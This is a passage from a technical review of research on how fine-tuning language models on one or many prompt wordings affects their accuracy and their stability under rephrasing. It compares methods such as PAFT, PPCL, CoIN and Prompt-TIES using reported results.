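Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) call this kind of preference "prompt overfitting" in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. By their definition, a model overfits to its training prompt if it does significantly worse with some other prompt that contains the same information.

Researchers trained small models to play two text games, one about finding objects on a grid and the other about tidying a house. Each prompt listed the goal, the possible actions, what the player could see and what the player was carrying. The first format separated these with line breaks, the second changed their order, the third put them inside tags and the fourth wrote them as prose. Models trained on the first format often did much worse with the others, and in some cases their success rates dropped by more than 30%. In the tidying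 game, Llama 7B succeeded 90% of the time with its training format and 72% to 79% of the time with the other three.

However, much of what the models learned carried over to the other formats. A 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 averaged a 38% success rate across the four formats of the tidying game before training and 83% afterwards. Even if it succeeded every time with the training format, it must have averaged at least 77% on the other three. But performance also became less even, as a statistical test found no significant difference between the formats before training but did find one afterwards.

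Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.99 or more for different game situations in the same format, but only 0.38 to 0.55 for the same situation in different formats. Training on one format hardly changed these figures, so the separation between formats was there before training and remained afterward.

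This experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, rather than SFT on written targets. Its formats also differed much more than Choi's wordings did. It shows that training on one prompt can make performance less even across formats, but not how often ordinary SFT has this effect.

In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three FLAN models to label table columns, for example identifying a list of cities as locations. They trained the models on one prompt template and tested them on that template, a plain rewording and a rambling, chatty version. Meng et al. conclude that training on a single template does not solve the problem of sensitivity to wording, because the models still did worse with the new templates.

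Their before-and-after figures are more favourable than that conclusion suggests. With 2% of the training data, the gap between the training template and a new one narrowed in 10 of 12 comparisons. For the largest model on one dataset, the gap between the training template and the chatty version fell from 8.2 to 4.0 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The clearest exception was the smallest model on the other dataset, where that gap grew from 18.9 to 24.3 points.

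Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on one template, using all the training data from one of the datasets, gave a much worse result. Its F1 score was 58 points lower on average with the two new templates than with the training template. The largest FLAN model, trained with LoRA on the same amount of data, varied by nearly four points, so more training data alone cannot explain Llama's drop. Updating all the weights may have contributed, but the models also differed, and Meng and colleagues did not train Llama with LoRA for comparison.

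A model may also become tied to the answer format of one prompt. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on synthetic examples of persona generation (inventing people who might react to a product change). They tested how well the model recommended one of five actions, such as delaying the change. On 11 cases, it was right 73% of the time with the prompt used in their application. It was never right with a generic prompt, partly because it named actions outside the list. The test was very small, and the generic prompt differed in more than wording.

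### How both findings can hold

After training on a single prompt, a model's accuracy can vary less across other wordings than it did before, even if the model does best with the training prompt. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on five tests of reasoning and reading, choosing the single training prompt in four different ways. Across 50 held-out prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 8.4 points before training and 3.5 to 4.8 points afterwards, and it fell in all 20 combinations of test and training prompt. They write that training with fixed prompts "significantly undermines" robustness, but this makes sense only in comparison with training on many prompts, which reduced the variation further.

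In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated probability distribution. The gains from training on one template similarly carried over to other wordings. Across four rewordings of the request, the fine-tuned models did better with their worst rewording than the original models did with their best.

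The toy model from the first section may explain why stability rises in some experiments and falls in others. Suppose training uses only wording A. The shared weight and the weight specific to A grow equally, so A's score is always twice B's. Both wordings start with a 0.50 probability of "Relevant". B is at 0.73 when A reaches 0.88, and at 0.88 when A reaches 0.98, so the gap grows from zero to about 0.15 and then begins to close. A model that starts equally poor with every wording can only become less even at first, as the 780-million-parameter model did in the tidying game. If a model starts with large differences between wordings, as Qwen3 1.7B did, the weaker wordings have more room to catch up.

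This explanation is only partial, because it does not predict the 58-point loss in Llama 3.1 8B, and real training can also make a model worse at handling other prompts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports this when the new instructions change the rules of a task, which is a harder test than rephrasing.

### The choice of training instruction

Other experiments support Choi's finding that the training instruction matters. Wei and colleagues compared four training prompts on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The prompt written by a person gave the highest average accuracy but also the largest standard deviation, at 8.0 points compared with 3.8 to 4.5 for the other three. Sadrieh also found that results from a single template depended on which template was used.

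The effects can extend to other tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (*Training Prompt Matters*, 2026) trained models on one task and then on a second, using 21 wordings of the second task's instruction in separate runs. The models scored similarly on the second task but very differently on the first task and on tasks they had never trained on. In one case, a model trained with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" did 65% worse on the first task than the model trained with the original instruction, while a model trained with another request for a summary did 91% better.

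Wordings that helped on one of these other tasks tended to help on the rest. Wordings that gave the model a lower loss before training also generally did better, perhaps because the model needed to change less to learn the task. This suggests that the pattern across tasks wasn't just due to bad training runs that harmed everything at once, since a bad run can't affect a loss measured beforehand. Shi and colleagues tested each model on the second task using only its own training instruction, so they did not measure whether these wordings also make a model more stable under rephrasing.

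## Experiments that put rephrasings into the training data

Training with a single instruction can already make a model less sensitive to rephrasing. Training on several wordings should help more, because no one wording then has an advantage. Two instruction-tuned models from 2021 established this approach, but only one of the two teams measured its effect on sensitivity to rephrasing.

### FLAN and T0

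In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model called FLAN on 62 existing datasets. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, and a program picked one at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. These templates add variety but aren't rephrasings, because they require a different target.

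FLAN was tested on each kind of task using a separate model trained only on datasets for other kinds of task. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. The main results are averages or best scores across prompt templates, so they do not show how much FLAN's performance varied between wordings.

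Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) measured how scores varied with prompt wording in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their public collection, P3, held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, written by 36 contributors. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on part of the collection and tested it on four held-out kinds of task, so both the tasks and the wordings were new. For each test dataset, they reported the median score across prompts and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores).

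They then varied the number of training prompts per dataset, from one to an average of about eight. More prompts consistently raised the median and reduced the variability. Adding prompts from more datasets also tended to raise the median but did not consistently reduce the variability. This suggests that stability depends more on having several wordings of each task than on having many tasks. T0's answers were chosen by ranking the options by probability, a method that Hua and colleagues later found unreliable, so some of the measured variability may come from the scoring.

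### Building the data

The first step is to choose examples that have a clear answer and keep their meaning when reworded. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) started with 141,947 multiple-choice questions from four public tests and kept 31,610. It removed questions that came with a passage, had blanks to fill in, were longer than three sentences, or were shorter than ten words. Very short questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning.

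A researcher can reword a task's instruction and use each rewording with every example, or reword each question separately. People wrote the FLAN and T0 templates, but most later researchers have used language models to write the rephrasings. For PAFT, a method that trains on hundreds of prompts, ten language models wrote about 450 prompts per task. The models were given human-written examples for some of the prompts and no examples for the rest.

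Someone then has to check that each rephrasing keeps the meaning and the correct answer. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that 93% of the paraphrases by Vicuna-7B, a small open model, were accurate, as were 95% of those by ChatGPT and GPT-4. In RoParQ, Choi gave the paraphrasing models the answer options and the correct answer so that they had the full context of the question.

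A drop in a model's accuracy is not a reliable sign of a faulty paraphrase, because the model may instead be sensitive to rewording, which is what the test is meant to measure. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 59.7% of RoParQ's original maths questions correctly but only 53.8% of the versions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had reworded, and either explanation could account for the gap.

Each accepted rephrasing gets the same target as the original, so it must ask for the same form of answer.

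The last decision is when each wording appears in training. Each example can appear in every wording, or in one wording drawn at random, as in FLAN. PAFT used one prompt for a few training steps and then drew another.

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled query-passage pairs for the relevance task in the first section and sets aside 100 for testing. A language model drafts 14 wordings of the instruction. A person rejects two, assigns eight to training and keeps four for testing.

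If all 900 training pairs appear in all eight wordings, one pass through the data has 7,200 prompts, or 1.08 million tokens at 150 tokens per prompt. If the program instead draws one wording per pair, a pass has 900 prompts and 135,000 tokens, about the same as training on a single instruction. Three passes then show each pair in at most three wordings. PAFT's training times fit this estimate, averaging 3.1 hours compared with 3.0 to 3.2 hours for training on one prompt.

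Generating the instructions takes very few tokens. Wei and colleagues used about 11,750 tokens to generate roughly 400 prompts for a task, or 29 tokens each, so 14 wordings would take about 400 tokens. Rewording each of the 900 queries eight times would produce 7,200 rephrasings and take around 200,000 tokens, which is still a modest amount. Most of the work is in checking the results. A person who spent 20 seconds on each would need 40 hours for the rephrased queries, compared with less than five minutes for the 14 instructions.

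### How a bad rephrasing teaches a wrong answer

Suppose one of the eight training instructions asks whether the passage is about the same subject as the query. The query is "How long do cats live?" and the passage describes breeds of cat. The passage does not answer the query, so the target copied from the original example is "Irrelevant". But the correct answer to the badly worded instruction is "Relevant".

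If the model gives "Relevant" a probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for the target "Irrelevant", its loss on this prompt is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Under a good wording, where it might already give "Irrelevant" a probability of 0.90, the loss is only 0.11. In the toy model from the first section, the size of an update is proportional to the gap between the model's probability and the target, which is 0.95 for the bad wording and 0.10 for the good one. The faulty prompt therefore produces an update more than nine times as large. Part of that update changes weights that all the wordings share, so it can also affect answers to correct prompts.

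With enough training, the model answers "Irrelevant" to both wordings. Measured stability rises because the answers agree, but the model has learned to ignore a real difference between the two questions. If the team had also included the bad wording in the test set, the model's accuracy would seem to rise too.

An error in an instruction affects more training prompts than an error in one question, and here it would affect an eighth of them. Zhao and colleagues combined ten instructions with ten examples for each of 700 tasks. If 5% of their instructions were faulty, those 350 instructions would produce 3,500 faulty training prompts out of 70,000.

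Some ways of selecting data also increase the proportion of faulty paraphrases. Choi tested Llama 3.1 8B on three wordings of each RoParQ question, with the answer options in eight orders. A question stayed in the dataset only if the model answered correctly in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. A faulty paraphrase easily produces this pattern. If 3% of the 18,542 maths questions had one and all of them were kept, they would make up nearly 8% of the 7,140 that remained.

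Some of the PAFT prompts are also clearly not rephrasings. One test prompt listed for RACE, a reading test, is only "Describe the setting of the article," without the article or the question. A model given this prompt as printed would have scored near the 25% expected from guessing, which alone would have raised the standard deviation across all 50 prompts to about 9 points. The reported standard deviations for RACE are around 2 points, so the models probably received something different.

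Wei and colleagues used another faulty prompt to train one of the single-prompt models they compared with PAFT. The instruction was to choose "the correct modal verb", although Winogrande's answers are people or things. The model still averaged 75% across the test prompts, better than two of the three models trained on more sensible instructions. It must have learned the task from the examples rather than from the instruction.

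### Several wordings of the instruction

Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with training on ten wordings of each example, using the same amount of data for both. Ordinary SFT used 100 examples for each of the 700 tasks, while the other version used ten examples per task, each in ten wordings. They tested the models on 56 new tasks, each with ten instructions reworded by GPT-4. The consistency rate in the table is the share of answer pairs for the same question that GPT-4 judged to agree. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

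| Model | Consistency before | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with ten wordings | ROUGE-L, ordinary SFT | ROUGE-L, ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 0.367 | 0.376 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 0.390 | 0.401 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 0.298 | 0.328 |

Consistency and answer quality improved for all four models. But for the two Llama models, most of the gain in consistency came from ordinary SFT, and training on ten wordings added only 2.2 and 0.8 points. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance, since the test had only 560 distinct questions. The consistency rate also counts two matching wrong answers as agreement, so the rise in ROUGE-L matters. Zhao and colleagues then added a second stage of training on the models' own answers, which raised consistency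 further.

PAFT's gains were larger, but its test was easier because the models were trained and tested on the same task. Wei and colleagues used 400 prompts and 20,000 examples per task. They compared PAFT with the single-prompt models described in the previous section, which had trained for the same number of passes. Over the same five tests, PAFT averaged 87.5% accuracy, compared with 80.3% to 83.3% for the single-prompt models. Its standard deviation across the 50 test prompts averaged 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 to 4.8 for the single-prompt models.

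These PAFT figures are for training in which the prompt changed every four steps. The paper's main results appear to use a different interval for each test, but this makes little difference to accuracy. Average accuracy was between 86.9% and 87.5% whether the prompt changed every one, two, four or eight steps.

The test prompts were not all new. Wei and colleagues write that the training and test sets were entirely distinct, but their appendix lists ten prompts from each set, and for HellaSwag, PIQA and RACE one prompt appears in both lists. This probably had a limited effect on the results, because the standard deviation across all 50 prompts would be larger if the model had done well only with the few it had seen.

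Some of the gain may also have come from the PAFT models answering in the expected form under any wording, rather than from choosing better answers. The task was to give a letter, and the PAFT models gave shorter answers than the single-prompt models. They therefore finished the tests in about an hour on average, while the single-prompt models took more than four.

Meng and colleagues trained models to label table columns using three templates that differed in wording and in the order of their parts. They tested the models on one of these templates and on the two new ones described in the previous section, a plain rewording and a chatty one. With small amounts of training data, these models had higher F1 than models trained on one template in all 54 comparisons. The smallest model gained the most. With 2% of the VizNet dataset, its F1 rose from 35.9 to 63.8 points on the chatty template,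 but only from 60.2 to 64.6 on the training template.

However, the models trained with three templates had three times as many training prompts. Those prompts also showed different cells from the same column, so they covered more of each column's contents. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment on SOTAB, the other dataset. They trained one model on every column with one template and another on a third of the columns with three templates. For FLAN-UL2, the largest of the FLAN models, the variation across templates was nearly 4 points after training with one template and 2.3 after training with three. The model trained on one template did best with that template, and overall performance was similar. In this fairer comparison, the main gain from training with three templates was stability, and it required only a third as many labelled columns.

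Training on three templates also reversed much of the drop in the fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose F1 had been 58 points lower with new templates. Its score with the plain rewording rose to about the level it had with the training template, and its score with the chatty version rose by 33 points.

### Rewording each question

Choi trained three small models on RoParQ questions with a more elaborate target. Choi prompted the models to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. The response had to include the paraphrase, the chosen option and a short justification. The justification came before the option for maths questions but after it for general knowledge questions, where the model wrote only the paraphrase before choosing.

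Choi reports consistency as −log₂ of the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings of a question. The table shows these scores converted back to the average standard deviation in percentage points, so lower values mean more consistent accuracy.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
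| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Accuracy and stability both improved in four of the six cases. The two exceptions were in maths, where Llama became more stable but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less stable. The test questions did not appear in training, but the same two language models paraphrased the training and test questions, so the style of rewording was not new.

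It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training, because the fine-tuned models were tested with the prompt about restating and checking, while the original models were tested with an ordinary one. Testing the original models with the new prompt would have separated its effect from that of training. There was also no comparison with ordinary SFT on the same questions. Llama's larger gains may partly reflect selection, because the dataset consists of questions on which the original Llama was inconsistent. Any change to the model would probably make it inconsistent on a somewhat different set of questions, so it would appear more consistent on these.

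Najafi and Fyshe (2024), in *RIFF*, used a simpler target. They trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, to classify short texts, with 16 labelled examples per category. A second model wrote eight paraphrases of each text, and all eight got the original's label. For a text x with label y and paraphrases z₁ to z₈, training maximised

log p(y | x) + (1/8) Σⱼ log p(y | zⱼ)

The factor of 1/8 gives the paraphrases together the same weight as the original, which limits the harm that one bad paraphrase can do.

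The effect on accuracy depended on how much of the model they trained. When they trained only a soft prompt, average accuracy over six tests rose from 76.1% to 78.3%. With full fine-tuning it stayed at 83.0%, and with LoRA it fell from 82.6% to 82.3%. The largest loss with LoRA was on TREC, a test of sorting questions by the type of answer they need, where accuracy fell from 89.3% to 84.8%. But training on paraphrases made models more robust to paraphrased test texts, again most clearly with soft prompts. The same model wrote the training and test paraphrases, so the test wordings were new but similar in style to the training ones.

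### Deliberately damaged instructions

People also type in a hurry and leave words out. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained four models on versions of a set of about 123,000 instructions with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged. They damaged instructions in six ways: deleting common function words, deleting random words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words and adding spelling mistakes. Each damaged instruction kept its original target. Many of these changes are not rephrasings, because deleting or replacing a word can alter the task.

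The gains were mostly small. On MMLU with every test instruction damaged, Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.4% after training on clean instructions and 72.8% after training on damaged ones. With clean test instructions, the scores were 78.1% and 78.6%, so training on damaged instructions reduced the drop caused by damage from 6.7 points to 5.8. It made little difference to the larger Qwen 2.5 model on this test.

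The largest gain was for Qwen 2.5 7B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With every test instruction damaged, it scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% after training on a half-damaged set. But it had scored 54.9% before any instruction tuning, so the gain only offset the robustness lost through ordinary tuning. For the other three models, training on fully damaged rather than clean instructions changed this score by 0.7 points or less.

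The results on GSM8K, the school maths test, are hard to interpret. After training on clean instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.6% with undamaged test instructions, 12.6% when a quarter were damaged and 44.6% when all were. More damage should not improve the answers, so something else in the test must have affected these scores.

The tests used only the six kinds of damage used in training, so the results do not show whether the models would cope with other kinds. However, the questions came from benchmarks outside the training collection, so the tests did cover new tasks.

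In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words of every training instruction and then tested Llama 3.1 8B with clean instructions. The resulting model did slightly better on several tests than one trained on intact instructions. The researchers suggest that the model can infer the task from the rest of the input. This helps when an instruction contains errors, but an instruction sometimes contains information that appears nowhere else in the prompt, and no model could reliably recover that information if it were lost. In one test prompt, the damage changed "correct adjective order" to "following adjective order", and Llama 3.1 70B chose the wrong answer.

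### How many wordings, and how varied

A fairly small number of wordings per task seems to be enough. Meng and colleagues got clear improvements from three templates. Wei and colleagues found that ten good prompts were often enough for PAFT, and that adding more, up to 400, brought only marginal gains.

Zhao and colleagues tried 1, 10, 20 and 30 instructions per task and got the best results with 10. They kept the total amount of training data fixed, so more instructions meant fewer distinct examples. With 100 prompts per task, 1 instruction allows 100 examples, 10 instructions allow 10, and 30 allow about 3. The decline beyond 10 instructions is therefore more likely due to having too few examples than too many wordings. In PAFT, adding prompts did not reduce the number of examples, and the benefit levelled off but did not reverse.

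In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, SFT on paraphrased instructions lowered accuracy. The training settings may have been unsuitable, and adding more wordings of the instructions cannot make up for that.

Less is known about how varied the wordings must be, because none of these experiments changed the variety while keeping the number fixed. PAFT provides some evidence that moderate variety can make a model much more robust to rephrasing. The ten training prompts it lists for Winogrande are all close variants of "choose the correct answer to complete the sentence", and one appears twice. The listed test prompts are more varied, and one includes an instruction to consider the emotional tone. Yet accuracy varied by only about one point across the 50 test prompts. This evidence is weak, because the other 390 training prompts may have been more diverse.

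The experiment by Liu, Zheng and colleagues showed that varying the wording of training prompts does not replace varying their format. A team that wants stable answers across layouts or question types should include a variety of them in the training data.

More variety also makes errors more likely. Najafi and Fyshe trained their paraphrasing model further, rewarding it for paraphrases that helped the classifier give the correct label. The model's score for factual consistency with the original text rose from 77.3 to 79.1 out of 100, but its score for differing from it in wording fell from 60.5 to 50.6. The reward also favours paraphrases that are easy to classify, but harder ones may be more useful for robustness.

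### Whether the gains reach new tasks

T0 and the models that Zhao and colleagues trained had both learned from many tasks, with several wordings of each, and both became steadier on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues' models also performed better on the 56 new tasks with both the original and the reworded instructions. The damaged instructions had a smaller and less regular effect on new tasks.

The other experiments tested new wordings or new questions within tasks that the model had practised. Good results on these tests do not show that the model has become better at reading instructions in general, because it can succeed by recognising the task from its layout and doing what it did in training. HellaSwag, for example, tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a passage, but in one of PAFT's listed test prompts for it, the question is which option will open a treasure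 chest. The model scored over 90% with every test prompt, so it apparently chose the most plausible ending whatever the instruction was.

That is the desired behaviour if every prompt means the same thing, but it is a fault when a user gives the model a familiar kind of passage and asks something new about it. A test for this would keep the layout of the training prompts but change the question, so that performing the trained task gives a wrong answer.

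## Head-to-head comparisons of training methods and what the gradients show

Most of the experiments above tested one method on its own data, so the methods are hard to rank. For his thesis, Sadrieh trained four models on the same examples with ten versions of SFT and gave them all the same tests. Sadrieh and Štefánik report most of the same comparison in a companion paper, with some extra checks and partly different results.

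### The methods compared

The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B, all base models with no instruction tuning. The training data had about 417,000 examples from 48 datasets, and the tests used 11 datasets from other kinds of task. People wrote all the templates, and Sadrieh discarded those that changed the task or had no findable answer. The main score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

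The baseline was SFT with one template per dataset. Three other versions used an average of 5.3 templates per dataset and differed only in how they grouped prompts into batches. All Shuffled mixed examples and wordings at random. One-at-a-Time used a single wording in each batch, as PAFT did. All-in-One-Batch put every wording of an example into the same batch, so each batch held fewer different examples.

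Two more methods add a term to the loss. PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning), which Qiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under different wordings. For an original prompt and a paraphrase, the loss is

L = λ₁ L_CE(original) + λ₂ L_CE(paraphrase) + λ₃ JS(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's output probabilities under the two wordings, averaged over the tokens of the target. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match:

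JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

Suppose the target is "Relevant" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. The two cross-entropy terms are 0.11 and 0.51, and the divergence is 0.06. Sadrieh set all three weights to 1 and averaged the divergence over every pair of wordings. With those settings, the divergence penalty would make up less than a tenth of the loss in this example. The cross-entropy terms already push both probabilities towards 1, and therefore towards each other.

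CoIN, from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compares internal states instead of outputs. Let h be the state for a question in one wording and h⁺ the state for the same question in another wording. The states h⁻ belong to a different question with a different answer. The loss is L = L_CE + λ L_ctr, with

L_ctr = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

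where sim is cosine similarity and τ, set to 0.05, controls how much small differences matter. If h has a similarity of 0.9 with h⁺ and 0.8 with each of two h⁻ states, L_ctr is 0.24. If all three similarities were equal, it would be 1.10. One of the h⁻ states always has the same wording as h, so a model that groups prompts by wording gets a high loss. A cap on λ keeps this term from outweighing the cross-entropy.

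Sadrieh developed the last two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. They keep the ordinary loss but change how the training program combines the gradients from different wordings.

### How gradients from different wordings conflict

Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the prompts in a batch. During All-in-One-Batch training, Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each wording before averaging. On the 1B Llama model, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights. The averaged gradient was about a fifth shorter than the separate gradients were on average, because they partly cancelled out.

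The figures for the 8B Llama model were similar, with conflicts on 64% of the trainable weights and a loss of 17.5%. In both models the conflict was greatest in the first layers and declined with depth. Sadrieh suggests that early layers depend more on the surface form of the prompt.

The wordings conflict less than these figures suggest. A weight counts as contested if the gradients from any two wordings have opposite signs, however small those gradients are. Five gradients with random signs would disagree on 94% of weights, so 57% reflects considerable agreement. The one-fifth loss in gradient length from averaging adds little information, because it follows almost entirely from the angles between the gradients. Their average cosine similarity was 0.54, and the average of five equal-length gradients with that similarity is 20% shorter than each of them.

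Training on several wordings is meant to shorten the average gradient somewhat. In the toy model from the first section, the first gradients for wordings A and B are (−0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0, −0.5). Their average is (−0.5, −0.25, −0.25), which is 13% shorter than either, although no weight has conflicting signs. The shared weight gets its full update, and only the updates specific to one wording are halved. Sadrieh does not report the conflict between different questions in the same wording, which would be a useful comparison.

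### Merging gradients by sign

Suppose three wordings give one weight gradients of +4, +2 and −3. Ordinary averaging gives +1. Prompt-TIES first takes the sign of their sum, +3, which is positive. It then averages only the positive gradients, +4 and +2, so the third wording has no effect on this weight and the result is +3, three times the ordinary average.

Before electing signs, Prompt-TIES sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradients to zero. Prompt-DARE instead drops a random 20% and divides the rest by 0.8 to compensate. If it dropped the +4, the other two would become +2.5 and −3.75, so the elected sign would be negative and the result −3.75. Both methods adapt earlier techniques for combining separately fine-tuned models. They need more memory than ordinary training because they store a gradient for every wording.

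### Which methods did best

The table gives the average ROUGE-L on the 11 test datasets, with the per-example variance on solvable questions in brackets. Higher scores and lower variances are better.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template (first) | 0.481 (0.149) | 0.638 (0.036) | 0.521 (0.133) | 0.585 (0.033) |
| All Shuffled | 0.522 (0.114) | 0.658 (0.031) | 0.548 (0.124) | 0.599 (0.033) |
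| One-at-a-Time | 0.540 (0.115) | 0.649 (0.029) | 0.539 (0.124) | 0.580 (0.033) |
| All-in-One-Batch | 0.504 (0.119) | 0.640 (0.034) | 0.547 (0.111) | 0.561 (0.034) |
| PPCL | 0.521 (0.124) | 0.655 (0.022) | 0.511 (0.143) | 0.569 (0.036) |
| CoIN | 0.510 (0.119) | 0.643 (0.035) | 0.545 (0.130) | 0.594 (0.030) |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 (0.067) | 0.643 (0.026) | 0.541 (0.056) | 0.550 (0.034) |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 (0.063) | 0.637 (0.029) | 0.540 (0.056) | 0.546 (0.033) |

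Training on several templates with the ordinary loss gave the best accuracy on every model. All Shuffled was best on three models, and One-at-a-Time was best on the 1B Llama. Single-template SFT was very sensitive to the choice of template. On Qwen3 8B, training on each dataset's third template instead of its first lowered the average score by 8.4 points.

The versions with several templates also trained for about five times as many steps. To check whether the extra training explained their advantage, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two small models on one template for five passes instead of one. The 1B Llama's average rose from 0.479 to 0.494, still below the 0.531 it reached with All Shuffled. The small Qwen3 model gained only 0.005, compared with 0.040 for All Shuffled. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional wordings.

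Another test in the thesis varied the number of templates used with All Shuffled. The small Qwen3 model's average score was 0.521 with one template per dataset, 0.532 with two, 0.538 with three and 0.548 with the usual 5.3. The 1B Llama's scores were less regular, and it did worse with three templates than with two. On new questions from the training tasks, both models improved with each increase in the number of templates, and the largest gain came from adding the second.

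Choosing a better single template was not a substitute. Sadrieh picked each dataset's best and worst templates using the scores of a model trained on all the templates. The small Qwen3 model scored 0.541 after training on the "worst" templates and 0.532 after training on the "best", and the 1B Llama did better with a random choice than with either.

### Whether merging makes answers steadier

On the two small models, which Sadrieh fully fine-tuned, merging reduced per-example variance by 44% to 50% compared with All-in-One-Batch, which uses the same batches. Merging also lowered the average score by less than a point on the small Qwen3 model and by 0.4 to 2.3 points on the 1B Llama.

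The size of the reduction depends on which questions count as solvable. Sadrieh counted a question as solvable if the model's answer reached a ROUGE-L of 0.375 under at least one wording, which is low enough for a partly correct answer to reach. When he required a perfect match, the reduction was 25% to 35%. The merged models apparently gave partly correct answers to many questions under every wording, which lowered the average variance under the looser rule.

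Most of the improvement disappeared with a different scoring method, which ranked the answer options by probability. Prompt-TIES then lowered variance by 11% on the 1B Llama and by less than 2% on the small Qwen3 model. Sadrieh prefers ROUGE-L because people use models to generate answers rather than rank options, and Hua and colleagues also found probability ranking unreliable. But merging may have steadied what the models wrote more than which option they gave the highest probability.

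Sadrieh also looked at six questions on which the 1B Llama was especially inconsistent after All Shuffled training. They came from COPA, a test of picking the more likely cause or effect. One asked whether a whispering couple or a tall person had blocked someone's view of a cinema screen. The All Shuffled model picked the tall person under three of seven wordings, and the Prompt-TIES model did so under all seven. For "The couple got engaged", the Prompt-TIES model consistently chose the wrong answer, "They took some time apart".

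Correct answers to the six questions rose from 20 to 29 out of 42. However, Sadrieh had picked the questions on which All Shuffled was least consistent, so almost any other model would have looked more consistent on them.

On the 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, the advantage largely disappeared. Prompt-TIES reduced the variance of Llama 8B by 23% compared with All-in-One-Batch, but PPCL reduced it further, and merging made no clear difference to Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh suggests that comparing LoRA updates weight by weight does not work well because they do not share a common coordinate system. The evidence for this comes from merging separately trained LoRA models, but Sadrieh's gradients were all for the same pair of LoRA matrices, so it is less clear that the problem applies. Another possible explanation is that the 8B models had much less variance to remove. Training a small model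 with LoRA would help to separate these explanations.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that conflicting gradients reduce accuracy. Both reports attribute All-in-One-Batch's lower scores to these conflicts. But Prompt-TIES removes the sign conflicts from the same batches, and it scored lower on average than All-in-One-Batch on three of the four models and only 0.3 points higher on the fourth. All-in-One-Batch's lower scores could instead be due to having fewer different questions in each batch. However, Sadrieh did not tune the learning rate for the merging methods, so they might have scored higher with a different one.

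### Disagreements between the two reports

Sadrieh's thesis recommends All Shuffled for accuracy, while Sadrieh and Štefánik find that One-at-a-Time most reliably improves results with the worst template. The two reports give identical scores for probability ranking but different ROUGE-L scores for the same methods, and the differences between schedules are small compared with these differences between reports.

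PPCL's worst-template score on Llama 8B is 0.563 in the thesis, the highest for that model. In the paper it is 0.470, below single-template SFT. The paper tested three of the datasets with one extra template each. Adding a template can lower a worst-template score but cannot raise it, yet CoIN's score rose from 0.502 to 0.530. Neither the thesis nor the paper explains the discrepancy.

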